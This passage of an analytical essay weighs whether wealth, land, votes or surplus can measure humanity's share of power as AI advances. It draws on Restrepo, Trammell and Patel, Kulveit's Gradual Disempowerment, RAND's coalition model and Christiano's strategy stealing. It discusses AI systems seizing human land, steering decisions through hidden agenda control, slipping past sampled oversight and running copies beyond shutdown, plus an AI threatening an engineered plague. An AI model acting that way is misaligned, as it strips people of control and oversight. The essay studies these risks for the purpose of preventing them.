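The human share halves after 100 doublings of the economy if the leak is 1%, but after only two if it is 50%. In the basic version of Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as compute, so the full rise in compute from 10^21 to 10^54 means about 110 doublings of the economy.

| Part of growth that leaks | Doublings to halve the human share | Human share after 110 doublings |
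|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 47% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2 | Practically zero |

Millidge believes that existing owners probably captured less than half of the new value in the Industrial Revolution, and that the same is probably true today. If this held for AI, humans would lose most of their share within a few doublings. But wealth can flow back to humans through taxes or rents. If 1% of human wealth passed to AI systems each year and 9% of AI wealth returned, the human share would settle at 90%.

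When *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* was reposted on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the few who kept their titles and estates, whereas eighteenth-century Europe had some 3 to 4 million nobles in a population of 170 to 190 million. Neither gave figures for landowners' share of national wealth, which Millidge's comparison depends on. Millidge accepts that many descendants live better than their ancestors did, and he expects most humans to get richer even as their share shrinks towards zero.

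Unlike the industrialists who overtook the aristocracy, AI systems might not work for themselves. Trammell and Patel say that new entrepreneurs will stop displacing old fortunes "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". A commenter on Millidge's essay similarly argues that if humans could build AI systems that were both fully aligned and competitive, they would be like aristocrats whose share of the industrialists and workers matched their share of the capital. Those industrialists and workers would use their knowledge to enrich the aristocrats, so there would be little reason for the aristocrats' share to shrink.

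Much of the disagreement between Millidge and the owners' side is therefore about whom AI systems work for. He agrees that there is little direct economic reason to build AI systems that act for themselves, but he expects some to appear through mistakes, malice or a gradual slide towards autonomy. He wants humans to prevent populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. Some of his readers thought the market would favour AI systems that act for themselves, because agents that can pursue long-term goals are more useful.

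In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that their conclusion follows if humans remain the main owners of capital and property rights last indefinitely, but he sees no reason to assume either. If AI systems can own property, he expects the best investors among them to end up with all of it. If they can't, he thinks they will find it very difficult to do business. The A-corp, which AI systems would run and humans would own, is one way for them to do business without owning property.

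Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, another LessWrong post, raises the more ordinary worry that owners have to be able to prove what they own and check that they are receiving the income from it, which gets harder as AI makes convincing falsehoods easier to produce.

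Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive after labour loses its value, and that it could still tax and redistribute capital. They suggest people might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, even when nobody needs their work. In a comment under their essay, Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that engineered diseases threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. States have depended on human officials, soldiers and voters, and he expects that dependence to weaken along with labour's share. He thinks the human share of capital is more likely to fall to roughly zero than to pass to the heirs of today's rich.

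*Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* argues more broadly that economists change a few numbers in their models but leave the structure of society alone. That fairly describes how Restrepo treats ownership. It doesn't make his wage formula wrong, but the formula can't show who will own the compute.

### Owning the land instead

If AI systems came to own most of the compute, humans might still hope to live on income from land and minerals. Their remaining influence would depend on how much those assets earn. According to Trammell and Patel, natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, excluding the extra value land has from being in a city. In the later stage of the two-resource example, humans hold 95% of the land and 30% of the compute. If land earned 5% of all income and compute earned the rest, humans would receive 33% of the total.

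Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to natural resources to rise eventually, presumably to 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but they think it could stay low for a long time. In the example, more expensive land would eventually bring the human share of income to 95%.

The aristocracy's experience suggests some caution about that rise. Every factory needed land, but landlords competed with one another for tenants. Factories produced far more per acre than farms did, and the industrialists kept most of the difference. Robot factories would be even less tied to particular landlords, because without human workers they could operate in deserts, at sea or in space.

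Landowners also collect rent only if someone is willing to pay it. Mowshowitz points out that powerful groups have often seized the property of weaker groups that held a large part of the wealth, while still respecting property among themselves. Human landowners with little compute would be one of these weaker groups, and AI systems would gain more from taking their land as it became more valuable.

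## Keeping ownership while losing decisions

So far, each party in the two-resource example has directed whatever it owned. Suppose humans now hand some of their property to AI managers. They still own 95 units of land and 300 of compute, but AI systems choose what happens on 60 of those units of land and what runs on 240 of those units of compute. Nobody has sold anything. At a land price of 200, the sums are:

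| | Humans own | Humans direct | AI systems own | AI systems direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 95 | 35 | 5 | 65 |
| Compute | 300 | 60 | 700 | 940 |
| Value | 19,300 | 7,060 | 1,700 | 13,940 |
| Share of 21,000 | 92% | 34% | 8% | 66% |

Humans now own slightly more than their original 90% share, but they have lost most of that share if we measure the wealth they direct. They direct 9% of all wealth if land costs 1, and can never direct more than 35%, however expensive land becomes. Whether humans have gained or lost share by ownership depends on which side of 120 the price of land falls, but they have lost share by direction at every price.

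How bad this is depends on what the managers do, since work that an AI system does as its owner wants still adds to the human share. The property that humans have delegated is worth 12,240. If managers use a fraction f of it as the owners want, we can credit that part to humans:

human share = (7,060 + 12,240 × f) ÷ 21,000

Humans keep their 90% only if f is at least 0.97. If the managers use nine tenths of the property for the owners and the rest for themselves, the human share is 86%.

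### Votes and shares among people

People have long faced this gap among themselves. In 1958 the council of ministers of the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, had six members. West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

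Luxembourg therefore had 6% of the votes. But its vote could change a result only if the other countries had cast exactly 11 in favour, and they could never do that, because each of them had an even number of votes. (Some other decisions needed the support of at least four countries, or of all six, and there Luxembourg could make a difference.)

The *Shapley–Shubik index* measures this using every possible order in which the members could join a proposal's supporters one at a time. In each order, the member that brings the total up to the threshold is decisive, and a member's score is the share of orders in which it is decisive. Belgium and the Netherlands, with 12% of the votes each, are decisive in 15% of the orders. The three large countries are decisive in 23% each, about the same as their share of the votes, and Luxembourg is decisive in none.

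A small holder can also have more power than its votes suggest. *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2023) describes a company whose three shareholders own 10%, 45% and 45%. Any two can outvote the third, so each has a third of the power.

They then put a second company behind one of the large holdings. Call the people Ann, Bob and Carl. Ann owns 10% of the company and Carl owns 45%. A holding company owns the other 45%, and Ann and Bob each own half of the holding company. Mizuno and his co-authors give each of them an even chance of prevailing there. If Ann prevails, she commands 55% of the votes and wins. If Bob does, the three blocs are again 10%, 45% and 45%, and Ann has one chance in three:

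Ann's chance of control = (½ × 1) + (½ × ⅓) = ⅔

Bob and Carl each have a sixth of the power. Ann has four times as much power as Carl, although she owns 32.5% of the company, counting her half of the holding company's stake, and he owns 45%. A wealth measure would rank Carl above Ann.

In *The network of global corporate control* (2011), Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston looked for the same gap in the world economy. They took 43,060 transnational corporations from a 2007 database and traced every chain of ownership leading to or from them. The resulting network had 600,508 companies and shareholders, connected by about a million ownership links.

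They measured each corporation's economic value by its operating revenue, roughly its sales. To measure control, they treated a majority shareholder as having full control of a company and the other shareholders as having none, then added up the revenue each shareholder controlled directly or through other companies. Under this rule, someone with 51% of a company that owns 51% of another controls all of the second company's revenue but has a claim on only 26% of its profits. The method also corrects for companies that own shares in each other, which would otherwise cause the same control to be counted repeatedly.

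A group of 737 shareholders, 0.61% of the total, held 80% of the control over all the corporations' revenue. Operating revenue itself was less concentrated, with 80% of it spread across 4.35% of holders. The highest-ranked holders had about ten times as much control as their wealth would suggest. A group of 147 companies, three quarters of them financial, held nearly 40% of all control and also owned most of one another's shares.

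The majority rule is crude, since someone with 49% of a company counts as having no control. But Vitali and colleagues got similar results from two other models of control. Their comparison with "wealth" is weaker, because they measured wealth by revenue, which is a poor guide to what a company is worth. They had no evidence that the 147 companies had ever acted together. A fund that holds shares as an investment may also make little use of its votes.

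Economists have argued about whether shareholders control the companies they own since the 1930s, when Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means claimed that shareholders in large American corporations had lost effective control of them. *How the network properties of shareholders vary with investor type and country* contrasts their view with later work on 27 wealthy economies, which found that large shareholders typically have power over companies. Ownership may therefore give a large shareholder plenty of influence while giving thousands of small ones very little. An AI system that chose how a large fund manager voted could influence many companies without owning any shares.

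Two AI developers have deliberately separated share ownership from the power to appoint the board. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's equity, slightly less than Microsoft. The Foundation also kept the right to appoint and remove every member of the company's board. If OpenAI sells new shares, the Foundation's 26% stake shrinks, but it can keep the right to appoint directors.

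Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no comparable investment. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. The trust therefore has almost no influence if measured by wealth, but may have more than half if measured by board seats. However, a large enough supermajority of the other shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

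People hold all of these rights at both companies, so neither case reduces humanity's share. But the same legal tools could let humans keep their wealth while losing control over decisions, or keep the right to appoint directors after losing most of the wealth.

### Why institutions have served people

The central argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that a right to choose directors or ministers is more useful to people whose cooperation the institution needs. Kulveit and colleagues think people influence institutions partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by taking part in them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and a company needs workers and customers, so both have to keep enough of these people willing to continue.

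Participation also lets people use their own judgement where no rule provides for it. A clerk can decline to enforce an absurd regulation, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler who knows they might refuse has a reason not to give the order. If AI systems did the clerk's and the soldiers' work and reliably obeyed, the ruler would lose that reason, even if the constitution stayed the same.

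On this account, people lose influence without anyone intending it. A company replaces staff because AI is cheaper or faster, and its competitors have to follow. A government does the same with its officials. As wages shrink, taxes on AI profits replace taxes on work, so the government depends less on its citizens' prosperity.

Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become harder for people to use politics to recover what they lose in the economy, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the proceeds on influencing laws and public opinion. The resulting changes then help those companies grow further. The economy and the state have so far partly checked each other, but both could come to depend less on people at the same time.

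Oil states offer a rough test. Political scientists have long argued that governments with large oil revenues are less accountable because they don't need to tax their citizens as much. Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it had well-established democratic institutions when it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has kept them. But Norway still needs people to run its courts, army and oil platforms, so its experience shows only that democracy can survive when a state depends less on ordinary taxes.

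Pensioners also have more influence than their work would explain. They supply little labour, but they vote in large numbers and politicians compete for their support. This is a good reason to doubt that influence must disappear along with wages. But pensioners' votes count because other people organise elections, accept the results and would object to a government that ignored the results. Much of the disagreement is about whether explicit rights could keep working once AI systems had taken over those tasks too.

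### RAND's model of collective decisions

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, counting votes and offices would miss much of the loss. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) instead propose counting the groups that can settle a choice, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research organisation RAND.

Moon and Boudreaux start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can determine the outcome if its members agree. It is *minimal* if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

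A committee of five that decides by simple majority shows how the metrics work. Any group of three or more members can win a vote, so there are 16 decisive coalitions, and the ten groups of exactly three are minimal. Suppose all five members are people at first, and AI systems then take over the seats one at a time.

| AI seats | Human seats | Minimal coalitions with humans only | Mixed | With AI systems only |
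|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement takes a fifth of the seats from people, but the number of winning groups that need no AI support falls much faster. After the first replacement, it drops from ten to four. After the second, people still have 60% of the votes but can win by themselves only if all three agree. After the third, AI systems can win by themselves for the first time, and people no longer can.

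Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway *AI enfranchisement*. Throughout the table there are ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so the change appears only in which members the coalitions contain.

In *human disenfranchisement*, people stop taking part in a decision and nobody replaces them. If two of the five original members leave, the remaining three decide by a majority of two, which gives three minimal coalitions of two members each. All three coalitions are still entirely human, so this time the composition metric stays the same while the other two metrics change.

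The table treats each AI system as an independent voter, but two copies of the same model might always agree. They would then act like one member with two votes. In the five-seat committee, that pair would have 40% of the votes but half of the power by the Shapley–Shubik index. If copies held three of the five seats, they would win every vote, and the two people would have votes but no power, like Luxembourg.

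The committee has then reached what Moon and Boudreaux describe as the end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If that coalition has just one member, *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls that member a dictator, the usual term in social choice theory. Having only one minimal coalition isn't necessarily bad, though. A five-person committee that requires unanimity also has only one, made up of all five members, and each of them can block any decision. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at who is in the coalition.

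The remaining pathway, *agenda control*, is harder to detect. Suppose the same five-person committee must choose between a park, a library and a swimming pool. Two members prefer the park, then the library, then the pool. Another two prefer the library, then the pool, then the park. The fifth prefers the pool, then the park, then the library. An AI assistant has no vote but decides which two options the committee compares first, and the winner then faces the third.

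| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park or library | Park, 3–2 | Park or pool | Pool, 3–2 |
| Library or pool | Library, 4–1 | Library or park | Park, 3–2 |
| Pool or park | Pool, 3–2 | Pool or library | Library, 4–1 |

If the members vote for the option they prefer each time, the assistant can produce any of the three results by choosing the order, without hiding anything or giving bad advice. All ten minimal coalitions still consist entirely of people, because people cast all the votes. The metrics reflect the assistant's influence only if we count the choice of order as a decision, in which case the assistant is the only decisive member.

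An assistant could also leave an option out. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control practically invisible because people wouldn't know which options they had never seen. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles.

If the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, falls from 20% one year to 2% the next, the advice may have improved or people may have stopped checking it. An organisation could find out which by planting some bad recommendations. If reviewers catch nearly all of them, the low override rate is reassuring.

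Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. These minimums can be set without a worldwide total, but calculating humanity's share of influence from Moon and Boudreaux's metrics would require one, which again raises the problem of choosing weights.

### Delegation that people can end

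Someone who hires an agent to manage a house still owns it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They accept that permanent disempowerment is possible but say that delegation alone doesn't establish it, because people may still have effective decision rights, available replacements, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In the process they describe, authority passes to AI systems and people's real influence erodes before the realistic ways of restoring it disappear.

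On this view, the 34% in the two-resource example shows how much humans have delegated. They still have 92% as long as they can take back what they delegated. By the same reasoning, the research that Claude leads at Anthropic still counts as human while people supervise it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that people can control what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals whose outcome isn't already settled, and to achieve them reliably. Power over the land is not enough for this, since a farmer who can't cook will stay hungry despite a great harvest. But people who never instruct the AI systems on their 60 units of land might still be in control if they can reliably get the food they decide they want.

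People don't control an outcome that is a foregone conclusion. Suppose the AI systems would grow wheat whatever anybody asked for. People who wanted wheat would get it every year, but they would find out how little control they had if they asked for rice. Chin and colleagues therefore require that people can reset their goals as well as set them.

This definition is attractive because it starts from what people want influence for, but it doesn't divide control into shares. This is because two groups with compatible goals can both be in control, and an AI system that accidentally disrupts the food supply can take control away from people without gaining any itself. Control also comes in levels, so someone may lose control over which crops a farm grows but keep control over whether there is enough to eat.

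Both replies require people to be able to change course when things go wrong. Chin and colleagues describe this ability as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, with enough capacity to overcome any obstacles. An owner who wants to take land back from an AI manager needs to notice a problem, understand it, and have a substitute for the manager and enough time.

An owner who checks only a few of the manager's decisions may not notice the bad ones. Suppose the manager makes 1,000 decisions a day and the owner checks ten at random. If 50 are bad, the owner has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them that day. If only one is bad, the chance is 1%, even if that decision was to sell the land. Checking the most consequential decisions first would make more sense, but the owner would need a way to identify them without relying on the manager.

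**Understanding.** An owner who sees the decision that needs review must also be able to recognise what is wrong with it. That is difficult if the manager supplied both the recommendation and the only analysis of the alternatives. Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. An institution could similarly ask a separate group to propose options before anyone sees the AI system's list.

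OpenAI's old non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, but it couldn't keep the company running without him. When it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

An owner can replace one AI manager with another, which gives the first a reason to do good work if it cares about keeping the job. But AI systems still manage the land afterwards, and a replacement built on the same model may have the same fault. For humans to manage the land again, they need people who know how to do the work. Those people lose their skills without practice, and an owner who pays them to practise has higher costs than competitors who don't.

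Something one owner can do may also be impossible for all of them to do at once. Suppose 60 people each own one unit of the delegated land, and there are only enough trained farm managers to run six units. Any one owner can dismiss an AI manager and hire a person, so each of the 60 could truthfully call their arrangement revocable. If they all try it in the same week, 54 will fail. Market prices had the same problem, since they did not hold when humans tried to sell all their land at once.

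If the same held for compute, humans could take back a tenth of everything they had delegated, or 1,224. Adding this to the 7,060 they already direct gives a human share of 39%, compared with 92% if each arrangement were judged separately.

**Time.** Even with all of this in place, owners have to act before the damage becomes permanent:

time to notice + time to understand + time to install a substitute < time until the damage is permanent

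Suppose these steps take 30, 10 and 90 days. An owner can then stop a manager who is exhausting the soil over three years, but not one who can sell the land in an afternoon. A law can help by requiring a person's approval before large sales, as the civil-society groups in Argentina asked for significant corporate acts. With compute, an owner may be able to switch off a chip in seconds, but that won't stop a copy of the program that is already running on someone else's chip.

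These conditions can get worse even while every contract still has a cancellation clause. Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state might be irreversible: AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly and complicated. The last two reasons would apply even if every AI system obeyed a request to stop.

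Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and to maintain the expertise and institutional knowledge needed to do so. The most direct check would be a drill. A tax office, for example, could turn off its AI systems for a week and record which decisions its staff could still make, how long those decisions took and how many were wrong. The drill would have to include other offices that might need the same staff in an emergency.

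## When a share misstates what its holder can do

If everyone agreed how to weigh land against compute, and humans could take back anything they had delegated, nobody would dispute humanity's share. The share could still be a poor guide to what people can do with their resources, partly because it doesn't show the total amount of resources.

### A smaller part of a larger total

If humans start with 90 of the world's 100 units of wealth, and total wealth grows a thousandfold while their share falls to 9%, they end up with 9,000 units, a hundred times as much as before. AI systems go from 10 units to 91,000. With a 9% share, humans have more wealth than they started with whenever total wealth grows more than tenfold.

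This is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people stay well off but lose influence. In Restrepo's model, wages likewise hold up while labour's share of income goes to zero. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that still looks rich. People who became poorer but still lived comfortably would not be absolutely disempowered, even if they had lost half of a large fortune.

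Whether a hundredfold rise in wealth rules out hunger depends on what people have to buy. Growth can increase the supply of clothes, medicines and films, but not the amount of land in a particular place.

Suppose there are 100 units of land, and humans and AI systems always spend the same fraction of their wealth on renting it. Total spending on land rises a thousandfold, and so does the rent per unit. The human budget for land rises only a hundredfold, so humans go from renting 90 units to 9. A tenant who had become a hundred times richer could afford only a tenth of the space they rented before. An owner who refused to sell or rent out their land would keep all of it, so the outcome also depends on which people own land.

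People could keep more land by spending a larger fraction of their wealth on it. To keep 30 units, they would have to spend more than four times as large a fraction as the AI systems do. Better technology would also help. If farms produced ten times as much food per acre, 9 units of land would feed as many people as 90 did.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems will outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Necessities such as food could then become unaffordable even while the economy produced more than ever. Things that mainly require thinking, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters, might be very cheap at the same time.

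They also suggest that markets might stop supplying human goods as people's share of spending shrinks. A smaller share alone wouldn't cause this. A bakery whose customers have become a hundred times richer has no reason to close, even if data centres are now a far bigger business than bread. The main danger is that a data centre could outbid it for scarce inputs, such as its site and electricity, which might force it to close.

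Growth helps holders of political office even less. If a parliament with 100 seats adds 900 more, each member's vote counts for a tenth as much as before. Much the same is true of winning a conflict, where strength usually matters only relative to the other side's. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the world's resources, humans' chance falls from 90% to 9%, even though they can now use a hundred times as many resources in the fight. If the chances depend on the squares of the two sides' resources, which favours the stronger side, humans' chance falls to about 1%.

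(Absolute strength can still matter in a conflict. A country that can destroy its enemy's largest cities may deter an attack even if the enemy has ten times as many missiles.)

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same two terms to culture and government. Their example of relative disempowerment in culture is many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art, spread knowledge more widely and build stronger connections between tribes, but their cultures remain marginal within the states they live in. In government, relative disempowerment might bring less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, but citizens would find it harder to understand or criticise decisions, and police equipped with AI could stop protests before they began.

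In government, absolute disempowerment means a state that treats human decisions as a security risk and issues laws nobody can follow without an AI's help. In economics, Kulveit and colleagues compare absolutely disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Such cattle may be well fed, so the term covers a complete loss of influence as well as poverty. Statistics on living standards would show only the poverty.

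### What is left after the cost of living

People can't spend all of their income on influencing the future, because they need some of it to stay alive. AI systems have costs too, such as electricity and replacement chips. A party's *surplus* is what remains of its income after it has paid for its upkeep.

| | Humans | AI systems | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Upkeep | 60 | 2 | |
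| Surplus | 30 | 8 | 79% |

The 79% doesn't by itself mean that humans have lost anything, since we would need a starting figure calculated in the same way to tell. But the surplus share can fall while the income share stays the same. If rents rise and human upkeep goes from 60 to 70, humans still have 90% of all income but only 71% of the surplus.

Political scientists already make this kind of deduction for countries. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, object to using GDP as a measure of what a state can spend on arms. GDP adds together the income that keeps the population alive, which they call "bread", and the income that a country could spend on either weapons or comforts. Their measure, *surplus domestic product*, removes the bread:

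surplus domestic product = GDP − (subsistence income per person × population)

They report that surplus domestic product captures the distribution of power resources between countries better than GDP does. When they tested the theory that this distribution shapes states' decisions to arm, models using GDP gave the theory mixed support, while models using surplus domestic product supported it strongly. This second result is weaker evidence for the measure because it counts only if the theory is right. Beckley, who also deducts the costs of a large population, reports that net measures predict the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than gross ones.

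Any such measure depends heavily on where its author draws the subsistence line, especially for poor populations. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) uses Angus Maddison's estimates for the year 1, when the average person produced about $444 a year in 1990 dollars. With subsistence at $400, that leaves a surplus of $44, about a tenth of income. But most people already lived in complex societies, which needed roads, courts, soldiers and officials to keep going. If those cost $22 per person, the actual surplus was only half the apparent one.

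The comparison of China and Britain in 1870 is just as sensitive to the subsistence line. Raising the line from $400 to $500 a person cuts China's surplus from $47 billion to $11 billion and increases Britain's share of their combined surplus from 65% to 88%.

The political scientist Klaus Knorr set the threshold higher still. According to Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, his *The War Potential of Nations* counts as disposable only what remains after most people have a politically acceptable standard of living. Suppose people in the example would vote out any government that left them with less than 80. Humans then have a disposable surplus of 10, only 56% of the total. They could survive on less, so Knorr's measure describes what a government can get people to give up rather than what they could choose to give up.

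People also can't postpone their upkeep for long. Christiano points out that they may need to stay alive to work out what they want and tell their AI systems. He thinks we could store some people and revive them later in an extreme case, but expects most of us would be very unhappy with a world where that was necessary. An AI that cares only about paperclips could exploit this need to stay alive by threatening to release an engineered plague, so humans may have to pay for protection as well as food. Machines also depend on complicated infrastructure, though, and Christiano leaves open which side's dependence is worse.

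Growth makes these costs matter less if they stay fixed. Suppose incomes grow as wealth did in the earlier example, so that humans receive 9,000 and AI systems 91,000. Humans still need 60, which leaves them a surplus of 8,940. AI systems need more electricity and chips as they expand, so suppose their upkeep remains a fifth of their income, which leaves them 72,800. Humans then have 11% of the total surplus, slightly more than their 9% share of income.

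The result can be very different if the cost of living includes land. Suppose 10 of the 60 units pay for the land where people live and grow their food, and rents rise a thousandfold. The same land would then cost 10,000 units, more than humans' entire income. People would be absolutely disempowered despite having a hundred times their original income, unless they already owned the land or learned to manage with less.

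### Spending on the present and on the long run

Even the surplus share assumes that humans and AI systems use their surpluses for the same purpose. People may spend theirs on holidays, while a paperclip maximiser can save everything for paperclips. If humans start with Christiano's 99% and devote a tenth of it to the long run, while the AI devotes all of its 1%, the calculation is:

human share of long-run spending = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1) = 91%

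| Part of human resources devoted to the long run | Human share of long-run spending |
|---|---|
| All | 99% |
| Half | 98% |
| A tenth | 91% |
| A hundredth | 50% |

With such a large lead, humans can spend half of their resources on themselves and barely reduce their share of long-run influence. But if they devote only a hundredth of their resources to the long run, the AI has as much long-run influence as all of humanity.

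Christiano thinks the simplest approach is to count only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. An AI that cares more about the long run than people do may gain a one-time advantage, but he says this doesn't change the basic dynamics of strategy stealing. In the example, humans would put their 9.9 units into a fund invested exactly as the AI invests its 1 unit. Both would grow at the same rate, so the human share of long-run resources would stay at 91%.

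This works only if humans leave the fund alone. Suppose instead that they have no separate fund and pay for the present out of each year's returns. Everyone earns 6% a year, and the AI side reinvests all of it, while humans spend five sixths of their return and reinvest the rest. Human wealth then grows at 1% a year and AI wealth at 6%. If growth compounds continuously, the time until the two are equal depends on the natural logarithm of the starting ratio:

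years to draw level = ln(99 ÷ 1) ÷ 0.05 = 92

After 92 years, humans are two and a half times richer, but their share has fallen from 99% to 50%. After another 92 years, it is 1%. Humans already earn the same return as the AI, so better investment advice wouldn't help. To copy its strategy fully, they would also have to save at the same rate.

A repeated disadvantage is therefore much worse than a single one. If humans gave up nine tenths of their resources once, their side of the ratio would shrink as much as if they grew five percentage points a year more slowly for 46 years. In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden notes that smaller groups have less reason to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as reducing the risk of extinction. If humans paid for all of this and it lowered their growth by one percentage point a year, AI systems would catch up with them in 460 years.

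Fixed living costs wouldn't produce a permanent gap. In the surplus example, the human income of 90 and the AI income of 10 could be a 5% return on wealth of 1,800 and 200. If humans always need 60 a year, AI systems always spend a fifth of their income on upkeep, and both reinvest the rest, the human share of wealth falls from 90% to 85% over the first 42 years. It then recovers, because 60 becomes a smaller part of human income, and is back at 90% after about 109 years. But people usually spend more as they get richer. If humans always spent two thirds of their income, AI systems would have as much wealth as humans after 94 years.

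Wei Dai finds Christiano's treatment of the long run "too glib". People might conclude on reflection that they should have given the distant future far more weight, and then even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value. If people had devoted 1% of their resources to the long run and later wished they had devoted everything, they would have 50% of long-run influence instead of 99%.

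He also doubts that the loss would happen only once, because people's values may not be consistent over time. Someone may sincerely plan to start saving next year, then prefer to spend when the time comes. Suppose one generation sets aside the 9.9 units, but the next two generations each spend nine tenths of what remains in the fund. If the fund and the AI's wealth otherwise grow at the same rate, the human share of long-run resources falls from 91% to 50% and then to 9%.

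Wei Dai sees this as part of a wider problem. He argues that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that correctly understands the user's ultimate goals and plans for them, especially if unaligned systems can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replies that he doesn't imagine users giving narrow orders such as "start a car company". They might ask an AI to make money and keep them in control of it, or to acquire flexible influence for them. An AI with those instructions could invest as well as any rival, but its user could still spend the proceeds.

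Wei Dai suspects that Christiano relies on narrow preferences when arguing that such an AI is safe and on broad ones when arguing that it can compete. Christiano replies that he means what people would prefer on reflection, including when they ask to stay in control. Wei Dai and another commenter remain unsure how an AI could follow those preferences without sometimes acting against what its user wants now.

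Christiano shares the concern that people may not understand or care about the long-term future, and that AI will give them new ways to harm it. He particularly worries about people handing resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, which does more damage than opting out of the competition. If humans put 9.9 units into the long-run fund and spend the other 89.1 on themselves, they have 91% of long-run resources. If they give 9.9 of those 89.1 units to the unaligned AI instead, their share falls to 48%.

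## Which measure should decide whether alignment has succeeded

When people give money to an unaligned AI that also holds money, humanity's share clearly falls. But if one side holds mostly land and the other mostly compute, anyone using that share to test alignment has to choose a measure first. Sienicki and Sienicki say that deciding whether humans have lost their influence involves normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented. The strategy-stealing argument still narrows the choice, because it works only with a measure that has certain properties.

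### What the argument needs from a measure

Neither Christiano nor Taylor lists these properties. What follows is an inference from the steps of their argument, and they might not accept it.

Shares have to add up across groups, because the argument splits humans into groups and sums what each group can get. Wealth at given prices and compute both add up this way, but the square root of land times compute doesn't. In the later stage of the two-resource example, that formula gives humans 169 units of influence. If half of them own all the human land and the other half own all the human compute, it gives each half zero, so the two halves sum to zero instead of 169.

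The measure must also assign equal shares only to groups with equal prospects. Otherwise, it could give a human group with only farmland the same share as an AI group that can train models.

Even when a measure has both properties, a group's share of influence doesn't guarantee it a similar share of the outcome. *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* includes a game in which everyone picks a number and the players who picked the most popular one divide the prize. Suppose there are 100 players and 100 numbers, and 51 players secretly agree on a number at random. Each of the others has a 1% chance of matching it, so the 51 can expect about 99% of the prize. The players are interchangeable and their shares of influence add up exactly, but the other 49 get almost nothing. Taylor concludes that a coalition without a majority can't guarantee itself more than a negligible fraction of the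 prize. Under her theorems, humanity could keep exactly a 30% share of influence and still be guaranteed nothing.

Finally, a fair trade shouldn't change anyone's share. A trade is fair here if it is small, takes place at the going price and leaves both sides content once they know the facts. If swapping land for compute raised a party's measured share, that party would look stronger without being able to do anything new. Suppose a unit of land costs 20 units of compute. With the weights w for land and v for compute, someone who buys a unit of land gains w and gives up 20v. Their total stays the same only if

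w = 20 × v

which makes the weights equal to market prices. So among weighted sums of land and compute, only wealth passes the trade test. But equal wealth gives equal prospects only if money can buy everything that matters.

| Measure | Do shares add up? | Do equal shares give equal prospects? | Does a fair trade leave shares alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Yes | Only if everything useful is for sale | Yes |
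| Compute | Yes | Only if compute settles the outcome | No: buying land with compute lowers the buyer's share |
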